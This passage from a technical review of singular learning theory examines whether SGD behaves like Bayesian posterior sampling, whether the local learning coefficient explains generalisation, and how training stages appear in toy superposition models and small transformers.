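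Momentum weakens the argument less. It combines the current gradient with earlier ones at each step, and Mandt and colleagues show that in the quadratic case this only rescales Σ. The common setting of 0.9 has the same effect on the steady state as making the learning rate ten times larger.

Weight decay resembles a Gaussian prior, but its strength depends on the temperature. If training minimises L_n(w) + α|w|² and the noise is equal in all directions, the steady state contains the factor exp(−nβα|w|²). Halving the learning rate doubles nβ, which sharpens both the likelihood and the prior, whereas Watanabe's theorems hold the prior fixed.

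### Comparing trained networks with the posterior directly

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, did not use the diffusion argument and instead compared the functions that SGD and Bayesian sampling produce. They trained up to a million networks from random initial weights on 10,000 images of handwritten digits to tell odd from even, then recorded each network's labels for 100 test images. They treated each of the 2^100 possible lists of labels as one function and counted how often each appeared. For the Bayesian comparison, they sampled from a Gaussian process, which approximates the prior and posterior of a very wide network.

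SGD and Bayesian sampling found functions with similar frequencies. For a fully connected network trained with squared error, 913 functions appeared in both samples, accounting for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. The probabilities of the common functions usually matched within a factor of ten, although the average function has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. SGD's mean test error was 1.88%, slightly higher than the Bayesian samples' 1.61%. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for convolutional networks, for an LSTM trained on film reviews and for other optimisers such as Adam. They concluded that the networks' preference for simple functions comes mainly from the architecture, and that the optimiser makes second-order differences.

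This is still the best evidence that SGD's outcomes resemble the posterior's, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the title suggests. Most runs stopped after the first pass through the data with no training errors, long before any steady state, so the agreement cannot come from SGD acting as a diffusion in equilibrium. It more likely arises because the functions that fill most of the space of initial weights are also the easiest to reach from initialization. Because the comparison is between functions, and many different weights compute the same function, it does not show that SGD finds the most singular weights. Some of the agreement may also be easy to obtain. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were nearly independent under both methods, so any two methods that tend to misclassify the same few images would produce similar lists of labels.

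Their own results also show that training dynamics matter. Functions found with the neural tangent kernel, which approximates gradient descent for infinitely wide networks and infinitely small steps, covered only 65.8% of the SGD runs' probability, whereas the posterior covered nearly all of it.

Other results are mixed. The learning-capacity measurements described earlier count against close agreement, because posterior sampling gave much higher values than SGD. But Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, calculated the posterior over attention patterns for a one-layer network that learns to copy the previous token. Their theory predicts that the favoured pattern switches abruptly at about 300 training sequences, and they confirmed the switch both by Bayesian sampling and by training with Adam. The posterior therefore correctly predicted what Adam would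 learn from a given amount of data, but the task's symmetry reduces the posterior to two numbers, and few real problems are so simple.

### Toy losses where SGD gets stuck

In *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, Corlouer (2024) tested the claim on models small enough to plot. Each model predicts y = Q(w)x, where Q is a polynomial in one or two weights. The true slope is zero, so the population loss is Q(w)² up to a scale factor and an additive constant. Corlouer ran SGD many times with batches of 20 examples and compared the final weights with the posterior. The learning coefficients in the table come from the resolution formula.

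| Loss | Learning coefficients | What SGD did |
|---|---|---|
| (w + w_0)²(w − w_0)⁴ | 1/2 at −w_0, 1/4 at w_0 | Moved to w_0 when the learning rate was large enough |
| (w − w_0)⁶(w + w_0)⁴ | 1/4 at −w_0, 1/6 at w_0 | Never left −w_0 if it started nearby |
| (w_1² + w_2²)² w_1² | 1/2 on the line w_1 = 0, 1/3 at the origin | Drifted slowly along the line towards the origin |
| (w_1² + w_2²)² w_1⁴ | 1/4 on the line and at the origin, with multiplicity 2 at the origin | Stayed where it met the line |

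In all four cases the posterior eventually concentrates at the most degenerate point. SGD went there in only two of them, and for the line it had not arrived after 5,000 steps.

The gradient of Q explains the two-dimensional cases, because the gradient of a batch loss is a random number times the gradient of Q. When the loss is (w_1² + w_2²)² w_1², Q is (w_1² + w_2²) w_1. On the line w_1 = 0, its gradient points across the line and has size w_2², so batch noise keeps pushing the weights off the line. Away from the line, the loss slopes down towards the origin, so the weights zigzag towards it. They slow down near the origin because w_2² shrinks.

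When the loss is (w_1² + w_2²)² w_1⁴, the gradient of Q and the noise are both zero everywhere on the line w_1 = 0. The noise shrinks as the weights approach this line, so no barrier is needed to keep them there. Corlouer shows that for models of this kind, the noise covariance near a critical point is proportional to the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. At the critical point, SGD therefore has no noise along any direction of zero curvature.

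SGD does differ from the posterior, and greatly so in the limit of large n, but two of the cases exaggerate the difference at realistic sample sizes. On the sticky line, the learning coefficient is the same as at the origin and only the multiplicity differs. The posterior density along the line is proportional to 1/|w_2| until |w_2| falls to about n^(−1/8), which is 0.34 at n = 5,000, so the posterior favours the origin only weakly. In the one-dimensional case where SGD got stuck, the posterior odds in favour of the more degenerate minimum grow as n^(1/12), which reaches 10 only when n is a trillion.

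The case in which every run escaped probably involves more than sampling. Corlouer found that escape needed a learning rate above about 0.007 and a w_0 above about 1.6, and that batch size mattered little. Gradient descent without noise leaves a minimum if the learning rate η times the curvature is greater than 2. The curvature of this loss at −w_0 is 32w_0⁴, so with η = 0.01 the limit is w_0 = 1.58. The sharp minimum was therefore unstable at that learning rate. A preference for flat minima that comes from instability does not follow the formula n L + λ log n.

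Corlouer's list of the main limits of these experiments includes their use of one or two weights, models linear in their input, and synthetic data. The experiments are counterexamples to a general equivalence between SGD and sampling from the Bayesian posterior, but they do not show how often large networks get stuck.

### Isotropic noise on a singular loss

Larsson studies the case in which the noise is equal in all directions, where a steady state of the right form is guaranteed if the process stays in a bounded region. The process is

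dX = −M ∇V(X) dt + √2 dB

where V is the training loss above its minimum, B is random motion and M is a large constant equal to 1/η. Its steady state is exp(−MV), so M plays the part of nβ. The question is how the process moves along the set where V = 0 when M is very large.

The function V = x_1⁴ x_2² is the loss w_1² w_2⁴ from earlier sections with the weights renamed. It is zero on both axes. The learning coefficient is 1/2 on the x_1-axis away from the crossing, and 1/4 on the x_2-axis. The process starts on the x_1-axis at x_1 = 1.

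1. The loss confines x_2 to a narrow range around zero, in which it fluctuates very quickly. For a fixed x_1 it has a Gaussian distribution with variance 1/(2M x_1⁴).
2. The average of MV over these fluctuations is therefore 1/2, whatever the value of x_1.
3. The push on x_1 is −4MV/x_1, which averages −2/x_1. It always points to the crossing and grows without limit as x_1 shrinks, so x_1 reaches zero in a finite time.
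4. Near the x_2-axis, the weights exchange roles. Now x_1 fluctuates quickly, MV averages 1/4, and the push on x_2 is −1/(2x_2).
5. This weaker push brings x_2 back to the crossing again and again but cannot hold it there. The process wanders along the x_2-axis in both directions and does not return to the x_1-axis.

The two averages of MV are the learning coefficients of the two axes. In the long run, the density along the x_2-axis is proportional to |x_2|^(−1/2), which agrees with the posterior at large M. If the loss has equal powers of both variables, as in a²b², the process instead reaches the point where the axes cross and stops.

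This calculation is heuristic, but Larsson proves a weaker version for any analytic loss. After rescaling, the Dirichlet form of the process, a mathematical object that characterises it, converges on each part of the zero set where the learning coefficient and multiplicity are constant. This gives a candidate for the limiting motion, but Larsson does not prove that the noisy process itself converges to it, or show how to join the pieces into a single process.

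The theorem also requires isotropic noise, and Larsson notes that the method does not cover the important case of noise proportional to the matrix of second derivatives. Corlouer's case is of this kind, and the difference is large. Suppose a model has slope x_1² x_2, outputs with noise of variance 1, a learning rate η of 0.01 and a start at x_1 = 1. If every weight has gradient noise of variance 1, x_1 reaches the crossing in roughly 10,000 steps. With real batch noise and batches of one example, 1/x_1² grows by about 2η² per step, so x_1 needs about 495,000 steps to reach 0.1 and never reaches zero. Near the crossing, isotropic noise pulls harder than batch noise. On Corlouer's sticky line the two kinds of noise have entirely different effects, since the loss there has the form w_1⁴ w_2⁴ away from the origin, and isotropic noise would carry the weights to the origin.

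Near degenerate points, SGLD's artificial noise carries it to places that SGD's own noise does not reach. SGLD is therefore a poor model of SGD there, although it can still be used as a measuring tool.

### SGD as slow diffusion

A trained network's weights often move more slowly than ordinary diffusion would predict, where the distance a particle covers grows as the square root of time. In *Almost Bayesian* (ICLR), Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026) model late training as sub-diffusion, in which the distance grows as a smaller power of time. They compare the weights to a particle moving through a porous material such as soil, where the pores are regions of low loss.

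They write the distance as R(t) ∝ t^(1/d_walk) and take from the physics of porous media the relation d_walk = 2λ/d_s. Here λ is the local learning coefficient and d_s is the "spectral dimension", which measures how fast the process spreads through the low-loss region. An equation with a fractional time derivative, which gives the process a memory of its past, describes how the probability distribution over weights changes. In the steady state the memory no longer matters, and the solution is

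p(w) ∝ exp(−γ L_n(w)/D)

The γ in this formula is a friction constant that multiplies the gradient, not the sampler's localisation strength. D is the diffusion coefficient, set to ξ^(2 − d_walk), where ξ is the length scale over which the motion is averaged. With γ = 1, the formula gives a tempered posterior with nβ = 1/D and a flat prior. D depends on the learning coefficient λ, so regions with different λ have different temperatures. Even if the formula is correct, it describes the distribution within one region and does not give the odds between two regions.

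The derivation assumes that D is a single number, constant within the region. To justify this, Hennick and De Baerdemacker start from noise proportional to the matrix of second derivatives, as Corlouer found. They prove that the noise matrix comes arbitrarily close to a multiple of the identity matrix for small learning rates and large batches. But the whole noise matrix shrinks to zero in that limit, so it comes close to any small multiple of the identity. The ratios between its entries, which caused the 5,000-fold error in the earlier example, do not change. The proof therefore does not remove the main obstacle to the sampling argument.

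The experiments are stronger evidence for sub-diffusion than for the steady state. In three small language models, the distance grew as time to the power 0.33, 0.32 and 0.49, and the power law fitted with an r² of 0.98. The paper also reports that d_s was at most λ, as its theory predicts. However, it calculates d_s by multiplying the measured power by 2λ, so the inequality holds whenever the power is at most 1/2 and does not test the role of the learning coefficient. The estimates of λ came from single chains of 400 steps with no burn-in, far shorter than the chains in the previous section's calibration.

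The formula for D is also very sensitive to ξ. With ξ = 0.5, their published values give D of about 2 for the smallest language model and about 10⁷⁵ for the image classifier ResNet18. They describe the formula as a scaling law rather than an exact relation, but a temperature near 10⁷⁵ would remove any effect of the loss.

They tested the steady state on a toy problem with 512 points in two interlocking half-moons. They trained 500 small networks by SGD, sampled the posterior by SGLD, and grouped the solutions into clusters. SGD ended in one cluster more often than the posterior samples did. After they adjusted SGD's frequencies using the formula with ξ = 0.5, the two distributions nearly matched, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009. But they chose ξ by comparing the theory's distribution with SGD's, and they started the SGLD chains from SGD solutions with low loss and low learning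 coefficients. In about 10,000 steps of size 0.00001, an SGLD chain moves a weight only about 0.3 along a flat direction. The test shows that one free parameter can make the two distributions agree over regions that SGD had already found, but most of the posterior probability may lie elsewhere.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker acknowledge that SGD may never settle, because label noise could keep probability circulating. They also say the theory is incomplete for adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which is used to train most large models. The conference abstract limits the claim to "vanilla SGD" and qualifies the steady state with "if it exists".

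### Why the order of limits matters

Even if the noise were isotropic and SGD did reach a steady state, Watanabe's theorems and Larsson's theorem would still involve different limits. Watanabe's theorems take the number of examples n to infinity, and the relevant singularities are those of the population loss. Larsson's theorem takes the learning rate to zero with the training set fixed, and the relevant singularities are those of the training loss.

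The model y = abx with true slope zero shows the difference, because its training loss is lowest on a hyperbola ab = c instead of on the crossing lines a = 0 and b = 0. At a = b = 0, the training loss is about c²/2 higher than on the hyperbola. Since c is about 1/√n, this gap multiplied by nβ is about β/2. When β is much smaller than 1, the gap is small compared with the noise and the process behaves as if the loss were lowest on the crossing lines, but when β is large, the difference between the hyperbola and the lines affects the process.

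Larsson's limit increases nβ at fixed n, so β eventually becomes large. The result then applies to the hyperbola, where every point is equally singular, so the process has no part that is more singular to move to. Taking n to infinity first instead gives the crossing lines and a pull towards their intersection. Real training happens at a finite n and a finite learning rate, so either description could be the better one, depending on whether 2S/(ηs²) is much smaller than n. Larsson describes a rigorous connection between the two perspectives as an open problem.

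A second difference is that nβ = 2S/(ηs²) does not contain n. The ordinary posterior sharpens as the dataset grows, but SGD at a fixed learning rate and batch size keeps the same temperature. For SGD to imitate the posterior, the learning rate would have to be proportional to S/n, as in the formula of Mandt and colleagues. In the earlier example, the posterior moved from the simple region A to the more accurate region B at about 54,500 examples. For an isotropic sampler with batches of 100 and s² = 1, the same switch happens when the learning rate falls below about 0.0037, whether or not data are added.

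The number of training steps does not appear in the formula either. Treating a longer run as a larger n, as *You Are What You Eat* does in its case for alignment, therefore requires a different argument. Corlouer offers one possible argument, which compares the weights after t steps with the posterior given only the batches seen so far.

### How wide is the gap?

Daniel Murfet accepts that some proposed direct links between Bayesian learning and SGD are false, and that closing the gap between the two would not by itself explain why networks generalise. But Murfet expects the gap to look less profound in time. Murfet thinks the posterior probabilities of different regions of parameter space will turn out to govern the statistics of SGD runs to a significant degree, although much of the work to show this remains.

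Sceptics reply that SGD is a meaningfully different process and that the theory covers only Bayesian learning. Some also doubt that the theory describes neural networks well even when they are trained by Bayesian learning. They argue that when a network has many more weights than it needs, the weight settings that compute a given function are not confined to a small region around any one of them, so a local exponent may be a poor measure of the volume the function occupies in weight space.

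Murfet's expectation requires only that the odds of SGD ending in one region rather than another roughly match the posterior's, so it does not depend on the steady-state argument, which fails for networks at several points. The results of Mingard and colleagues are encouraging for functions with high probability, and the calculations for y = abx and Corlouer's non-sticky line show batch noise moving weights in the direction the posterior favours. The sticky line and the separated minima count against the expectation, because there the outcome depends on where the run started. Nobody has yet measured, at several learning rates and batch sizes, how often SGD ends in each of two regions with known free energies in a large network's weight space.

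## Does a low learning coefficient explain why trained networks generalise?

Suppose that SGD did tend to end in the regions of weight space that the posterior favours. Some advocates of singular learning theory have argued that this would explain why networks with far more weights than training examples still predict well on new data. The argument has four parts:

1. A Bayesian learner has an expected error of λ/n, so a low learning coefficient means a low error.
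2. A single trained network has roughly the same error as the Bayesian average.
3. SGD tends to find weights with a low learning coefficient.
4. Weights with a low learning coefficient compute a simple function, and the patterns in real data are mostly simple.

Hoogland's essay *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* equates complex singularities with fewer effective parameters, simpler functions and better generalisation, but it also lists many obstacles. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, was less cautious in its summary of Hoogland's 2025 talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, stating that the theory explains why neural networks generalise.

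### What the Bayesian formula promises

The λ/n formula is a theorem under Watanabe's conditions, and Furman and Lau conclude that any method for estimating λ also estimates Bayesian generalisation error. But the formula measures error above L(w_0), the lowest loss the model can reach, and does not establish that either this loss or λ is low. Murfet and colleagues found in small networks that λ rises as the true function becomes more complex relative to the model. The formula therefore guarantees a low error only when the true function suits the architecture.

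The formula also gives an average over possible datasets. In *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (2010), Watanabe shows that the generalisation error and the cross-validation error add up to about 2λ/n. If the cross-validation error is unusually low on a particular dataset, the generalisation error will therefore be unusually high.

### One network instead of an average

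In singular models, the weights with the lowest training loss generally predict worse than the posterior average. In a 2009 book, Watanabe proved that the expected error is C/n for these weights and λ/n for the posterior average, where C comes from the maximum of a Gaussian process over the optimal set.

A small model shows how large the difference can be. Let the model be a single wave,

y = a √2 cos(kx) + noise

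where k is a whole number from 1 to 1,000, x is spread evenly between 0 and π, and the noise has variance 1. The truth is pure noise, so a = 0 is optimal for every k. The excess loss is a²/2 whatever k is, so λ = 1/2.

For each k, the best-fitting amplitude a is a random number of size about 1/√n, and it lowers the training loss by a²/2. Minimising the training loss means choosing the k that fits the noise best. The largest of the 1,000 values of a² averages about 12/n, so the expected error is about 6/n, or 12 times λ/n. With a million waves the expected error would be about 12.5/n, and λ would still be 1/2. Bayesian averaging does better because it combines many wrong waves, which largely cancel.

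A third way to predict is to draw one weight setting at random from the posterior, which Watanabe studied in *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007). The expected error is (λ + ν)/n, where ν, the singular fluctuation, is half the sum of the posterior variances of the training examples' log-likelihoods. In the wave model, ν is about 2.5.

| Method of prediction | n × expected error, regular model with one parameter | n × expected error, wave model |
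|---|---|---|
| Average over the posterior | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One random draw from the posterior | 1 | about 3 |
| Weights with the lowest training loss | 0.5 | about 6 |

A network trained by SGD may behave more like a random draw from the posterior than like the exact minimiser of the training loss, since training usually stops early and the noise keeps the weights moving. Its error would then depend on ν as well as λ. The gap between test and training error is 2ν/n even for the Bayesian average, and in the wave model that gap is ten times λ/n. In some singular models no exact minimiser exists, because the training loss keeps falling as the weights grow without limit.

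The local learning coefficient (LLC) cannot determine the test error of a single network, because two weight settings that compute the same function have the same test error but can have different coefficients. Muta and Imaizumi give an example with a rank-one target and a linear network that has three inputs, two hidden units and ten outputs. Two weight settings that compute the target exactly have coefficients of 7 and 10.5.

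Muta and Imaizumi also prove a bound that does apply to single networks. They say that the link between the local coefficient and generalisation had until then been only empirical. If the trained weights lie within a distance δ of a global minimiser w_0 of the population loss, then with high probability

test loss ≤ training loss + 96 √(2λ(w_0)LB/n) + Cδ² + η

Here B is an upper limit on the loss near w_0, L measures how quickly the loss changes with the weights, and C is a constant. A smaller margin η makes the guarantee less certain. The model must be able to represent the best possible predictor, and the loss must be analytic.

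The bound is weak in practice. With LB = 1 and λ = 50, the square-root term stays above 0.1 until n reaches about 92 million, and Cδ² does not shrink with more data. A network that has fitted noise is also unlikely to be near a minimiser of the population loss. The proof uses λ only through the earlier inequality between 2λ and the number of curved directions at w_0. Using that number directly would give a bound at least as tight, so the theorem does not show that the finer information in λ helps.

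### Skalse's criticism

The evidence that SGD favours degenerate weights is mixed, as the previous section described. Joar Skalse, a co-author of *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, accepts in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that gradient descent is empirically close to Bayesian sampling. He instead disputes the claim that a low learning coefficient means a simple function.

Skalse points out that a network with 500,000 parameters trained on 50,000 images of digits generalises well, whereas we would expect a polynomial with 500,000 coefficients fitted to 50,000 points to do badly. Redundant parameters alone cannot explain this, because the network can usually fit random labels too. It must therefore have a bias towards simple functions. This bias depends on the prior and on the map from parameters to functions, but Watanabe's theorem holds for almost any prior and any analytic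 map, including maps that favour complicated functions. To explain generalisation with the theorem, we must also assume that low learning coefficients correspond to simple functions. Skalse thinks this is probably true of neural networks, but that once we assume it, we no longer need the algebraic geometry.

Patrick Foré objects, in *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, that the theory does not ignore the parameter map, because λ depends on the true distribution, the prior and the map. This is correct, but it does not answer the criticism. The theorem gives the error rate for a given map without showing that the maps of neural networks give low coefficients to the functions we care about.

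Skalse's own example does not work as intended. It models polynomials up to degree four with 15 parameters, where the coefficient of x^k is a product of k + 1 parameters. Skalse argues that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient of the functions that fit one data point, because many directions in parameter space leave it unchanged. But the squared difference between a product of parameters and a target value has λ = 1/2, whether or not the target is zero. With enough data to determine all five coefficients, Watanabe's rule for sums therefore gives λ = 5/2 for every polynomial in the model. The constant function has multiplicity 11 and x⁴ has only 7, so the volume of near-optimal parameters is, if anything, larger for the constant. With one data point, λ is 1/2 at every solution.

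### A model that prefers a lookup table

Lau and colleagues reply to Skalse with an example that does work. Let f_1 be a simple function, such as the identity, and let f_2 be a random lookup table. The model has one parameter w between 0 and 1:

f(x, w) = w⁸ f_1(x) + (1 − w⁸) f_2(x)

To keep the formulas short, suppose that the mean squared difference between f_1 and f_2 is 2.

If f_1 is the truth, the best setting is w = 1 and the excess loss is (1 − w⁸)². Near w = 1 this is about 64(1 − w)², which is below ε when 1 − w is less than √ε/8. The volume of this region shrinks as ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2.

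If f_2 is the truth, the best setting is w = 0 and the excess loss is w¹⁶. This is below ε when w is less than ε^(1/16), so λ = 1/16.

At ε = 0.0001, the settings that nearly compute the lookup table fill 56% of the interval, and those that nearly compute the identity fill 0.13%. The Bayesian error is 1/(16n) when the lookup table is true and 1/(2n) when the identity is true, so this learner is better at learning the complicated function. However, data easily outweigh the preference for the lookup table. If the identity is true, each example favours it by one nat on average, while the difference in λ log n favours the lookup table by only about 4 nats at n = 10,000.

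Lau and colleagues conclude that the LLC measures how hard a function is for a particular model to represent, not how complex the function itself is. They agree with Skalse that explaining the simplicity bias of networks by a preference for low coefficients would be circular. But they find the example contrived, because a network's parameters act more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made functions. They therefore think the LLC may track complexity in the ordinary sense for neural networks, and they suggest this as a direction for research.

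The bound that Troiani and Murfet proved for the Solomonoff distribution partly supports this intuition. Under the bound, data with a low loss and a low λ have a short description, apart from a constant that includes the length of the model's program. In the example, that program contains the lookup table, so the table's complexity is part of the constant. The code for a neural network architecture is too short to contain such a table, so a low λ should imply a fairly short description of what the network computes, provided that the other constants are small. But the converse can fail, because a simple function may be hard for an architecture to express and so have a high λ. The theorem on prediction error then gives only a weak guarantee.

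Murfet concedes much of this in the discussion below Skalse's post. Murfet thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all. But Murfet says the known coefficients for tanh, shallow ReLU and deep linear networks are far from enough to explain why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data. The theory reduces this second question to why L(w_0), λ and ν are low for such networks and data. Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism. Murfet also said that people had left meetings wrongly believing that the theory had settled the second question.

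### Compressing language models

If a low coefficient means a short description, networks with low coefficients should be easier to compress. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) tested this on models of up to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of language models with public training checkpoints. They also proved a supporting theorem for the case where the model contains the true distribution. A code can specify first a distribution from the model and then the data, with an excess length that has the same λ and m terms as the free energy formula, plus a bounded remainder. This code uses shorter descriptions for distributions that occupy more parameter volume, so "simple" again means simple relative to that model.

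In the main experiment, they rounded every weight to a grid of evenly spaced values and looked for the coarsest grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Across checkpoints from a large range of training steps, the number of intervals in that grid was close to linear in the estimated LLC, with an R² of 0.98. Models with higher LLC estimates were also harder to compress by factorising their weight matrices.

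This is good evidence that the estimates measure something real in large transformers, where no exact values exist, but it is weaker evidence for the theory's explanation. The paper derives the number of bits per weight as λ/d × log₂(1/ε), where d is the number of parameters. Since λ is at most d/2, a tolerance of 0.5 gives at most half a bit per weight, but the coarsest grid the method allows uses two. The formula applies to small tolerances and omits constants that matter here. It also makes the number of bits linear in λ, so the number of intervals should grow exponentially with λ, but the paper fits a straight line to the number of intervals.

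The correlation could have two other causes. The estimates rise with training time along every curve, so they would also correlate with anything else that rises during training. Both measurements also depend on how much the loss increases when the weights move slightly. Small rounding errors and a sampler strongly pulled towards its starting point both raise the loss in proportion to the sum of the curvatures.

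Urdshals and colleagues name the sensitivity of the estimates to sampler settings, and their likely distance from the true values, as the main limitations.

### Image classifiers on CIFAR-10

The best-known evidence linking the LLC to generalisation comes from the ResNet18 networks that Lau and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. They varied one setting of SGD at a time:

| Setting varied | Values | Held fixed | Training steps |
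|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.005, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 | Batch size 512, no momentum | 30,000 |
| Batch size | 16, 32, 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 | Learning rate 0.01, no momentum | 100,000 |
| Momentum | 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 | Learning rate 0.05, batch size 512 | 20,000 |

They repeated each run with five random seeds, which changed the initial weights, the training path and the sampling noise but not the data split. They calibrated the sampler once for each series and used the same settings for every network and checkpoint in it. They removed the few negative or divergent estimates by hand.

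Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum all gave lower estimates of the learning coefficient and higher test accuracy. Most training losses fell to zero, so the training loss could not have distinguished these networks. Repeating the learning rate and batch size experiments with momentum gave similar results, and stronger weight decay also lowered the estimates.

The three series are less independent than they look, because in the diffusion picture of the previous section, a higher learning rate, a smaller batch and more momentum all raise the temperature of SGD. Any quantity that falls steadily as the temperature rises would show the same pattern, even if it were unrelated to generalisation. The batch-size series also varied the amount of training. With 50,000 images, training for 100,000 steps uses each image 32 times at a batch size of 16 and about 2,000 times at 1,024.

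Ordinary flatness is an obvious alternative explanation. Researchers had linked large batches to sharp minima and poor generalisation before anyone estimated an LLC. The short sampling chains described earlier make flatness hard to separate from a low learning coefficient, because a direction with curvature below about 0.1 contributes to the estimate roughly in proportion to its curvature instead of the full ½. A lower estimate may therefore reflect smaller curvatures rather than fewer curved directions. Lau and colleagues point out that their estimator resembles existing flatness measures, which become a multiple of the summed curvature when the samples are Gaussian.

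So the correlation shows that the LLC estimate contains information about test accuracy that the training loss lacks. It does not show that a low LLC causes good generalisation, or that the LLC predicts generalisation better than curvature does. Lau and colleagues say it is unknown whether the link between the learning coefficient and generalisation holds outside Bayesian learning.

Cullen and colleagues provide a partial check on a different task, modular addition. They found that the relationship between the LLC curve and the emergence of generalisation held across several moduli, network widths, learning rates and amounts of weight decay. They compared the two over time within each run, so their results do not show whether the LLC can predict which of two finished networks will generalise better.

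*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) uses a stricter procedure that would suit the LLC. It fixes the dataset, architecture and training algorithm, varies the hyperparameters and keeps only networks with a small training loss. It then counts how often a pair of measures puts two networks' generalisation gaps in the wrong order, and checks the fit and signs of a linear regression. It also pools networks from different sources, which exposes measures that work only within one series. Pooling would be difficult with current LLC estimates, because Lau and colleagues recommend comparing values only between models that share a context, and sampler settings that make estimates comparable within one series may not suit another architecture.

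## Training stages and Bayesian phase transitions

During training, a network's loss often stays nearly flat for a long time, drops sharply and then flattens again. The Bayesian posterior can also shift suddenly as the number of examples grows. In the earlier two-region example, it moved from region A to region B at about 54,500 examples. Researchers who use singular learning theory conjecture that the sudden changes in training reflect shifts of this kind.

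### Two kinds of transition

Chen and colleagues define a Bayesian phase transition from region α to region β. It happens at a critical sample size n_cr if α holds more posterior probability than β when n is just below n_cr, and less when n is just above it. With only the two leading terms of the free energy,

n_cr / log n_cr = (λ_β − λ_α) / (L_α − L_β)

The transition therefore comes later when β is much more complex than α or only slightly more accurate. The definition compares only these two regions, so a transition from α to β can occur while nearly all the probability is in some other region.

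A dynamical transition occurs in a single training run when the weights stay near one critical point of the loss (a point where the gradient is zero) and later reach another without passing a third. A training stage is the period between two such transitions, and it often appears as a plateau in the loss.

Sample size and training time are different. The posterior at n = 1,000 depends on the 1,000 examples but not on where the posterior was at n = 900, whereas the weights at step 1,000 depend on the weights at step 900. If the dataset is fixed, more training steps add no data, so the posterior stays the same. If every batch contains new examples, a researcher can treat the number of examples seen so far as n, but the temperature of SGD at a constant learning rate doesn't fall as examples accumulate (see the section on SGD and the posterior).

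Chen and colleagues link the two kinds of transition with the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which is that whenever training takes a network from α to β, there is also a Bayesian transition from α to β at some sample size. The hypothesis does not predict the training step at which the network changes. Chen and colleagues do not claim the reverse, since a high loss barrier could prevent SGD from making a transition that the posterior makes.

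The hypothesis is easier to satisfy than it sounds, because the equation for n_cr almost always has a solution when β has a lower loss and a higher learning coefficient than α, unless the neglected constants prevent it. Testing the hypothesis therefore mostly means checking that the learning coefficient rises whenever the loss drops.

### Polygons in a toy model

The toy model of superposition, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, is a small network that has to represent more features than it has dimensions. In the version that Chen and colleagues studied, each example has six inputs, of which exactly one is nonzero, with a random size between 0 and 1. The network compresses the inputs into two numbers and reconstructs them:

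f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W has one column of two numbers for each input, so we can draw the weights as six arrows in a plane. Chen and colleagues derived the population loss exactly and proved that certain regular polygons are critical points. In the 5-gon, five arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon and the network ignores the sixth input. The 5⁺-gon is the same, except that the network always outputs 1/12 for the sixth input, that input's average value. The 6-gon represents all six inputs.

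Except at the 4-gons, the learning coefficient of each point is half the number of independent directions in which the loss changes. The network has 18 parameters. At the 6-gon, only rotating the whole figure leaves the loss the same, so the coefficient is 17/2 = 8.5. At the 5-gon, the sixth arrow and its bias can also vary without changing the loss, which removes three more directions and gives 14/2 = 7. The 5⁺-gon has a coefficient of 8.5. The loss is not analytic at the 4-gons, so Chen and colleagues estimated their coefficients by sampling.

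They both predicted and observed one Bayesian transition, the move from the 5-gon to the 6-gon near n = 600 described earlier. The prediction includes a constant for the prior, which penalises the 6-gon's larger weights. To test it, they sampled the posterior for ten random datasets at each n and sorted the samples by the number of corners in the outline of the arrows and the number of positive biases. The sorting became unreliable below n = 400.

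The training experiments used SGD on 1,000 examples for 4,500 passes through the data, starting near a 4-gon. Fewer than a third of 30 runs had a transition. In those runs, the loss fell in steps while the estimated LLC rose in steps, a pattern called opposing staircases. One sequence went from a 4-gon with a positive bias to the 5-gon and then to the 5⁺-gon. The critical sample size for the move to the 5-gon was about 380, calculated using an estimated LLC for the 4-gon. For two transitions between other kinds of 4-gon, the calculation was inconclusive because the sample sizes were so small.

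Two of the results fit the Bayesian picture badly. SGD never moved from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, although with 1,000 examples the published free energies favour the 6-gon by about 1,700 to 1. SGD did move from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon, which the same free energy formula favours only above about 1,590 examples. At 1,000 examples, the formula favours the 5-gon by about 30 to 1, and sampling noise in one dataset is too small to reverse that. Counting repeated examples as new data would make n 4.5 million, which would explain the move to the 5⁺-gon but make the missing 6-gon harder to explain.

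### Stages in transformers

No one has a list of critical points for a transformer, so Hoogland and colleagues used the LLC curve to find stages, then looked for changes in the network during each one. They smoothed the curve, calculated its slope against the logarithm of training time, and put a stage boundary wherever the slope was close to zero. This gave five stages for each of their two transformers.

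| Model | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0–900 | Learned which token usually follows the current one |
| Language model | 900–6,500 | Learned common sequences of three and four tokens, and began to use token positions |
| Language model | 6,500–8,500 | Formed attention heads that look at the previous token |
| Language model | 8,500–17,000 | Formed induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it |
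| Language model | After 17,000 | No significant change found |
| Regression transformer | 0–1,000 | Learned the best prediction that ignores the examples in its input |
| Regression transformer | 1,000–40,000 | Learned to use those examples |
| Regression transformer | 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | Became less accurate on unusually large inputs, while many normalisation weights shrank to zero |
| Regression transformer | After 320,000 | No significant change found |

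They checked the stages with measurements that do not use the LLC. For example, the language model's predictions came closest to the statistics of token pairs almost exactly at the end of the first stage, when they were within 0.3 nats of the best possible match. Removing the position information began to hurt the model only in the second stage. Training runs with other random seeds divided into similar stages.

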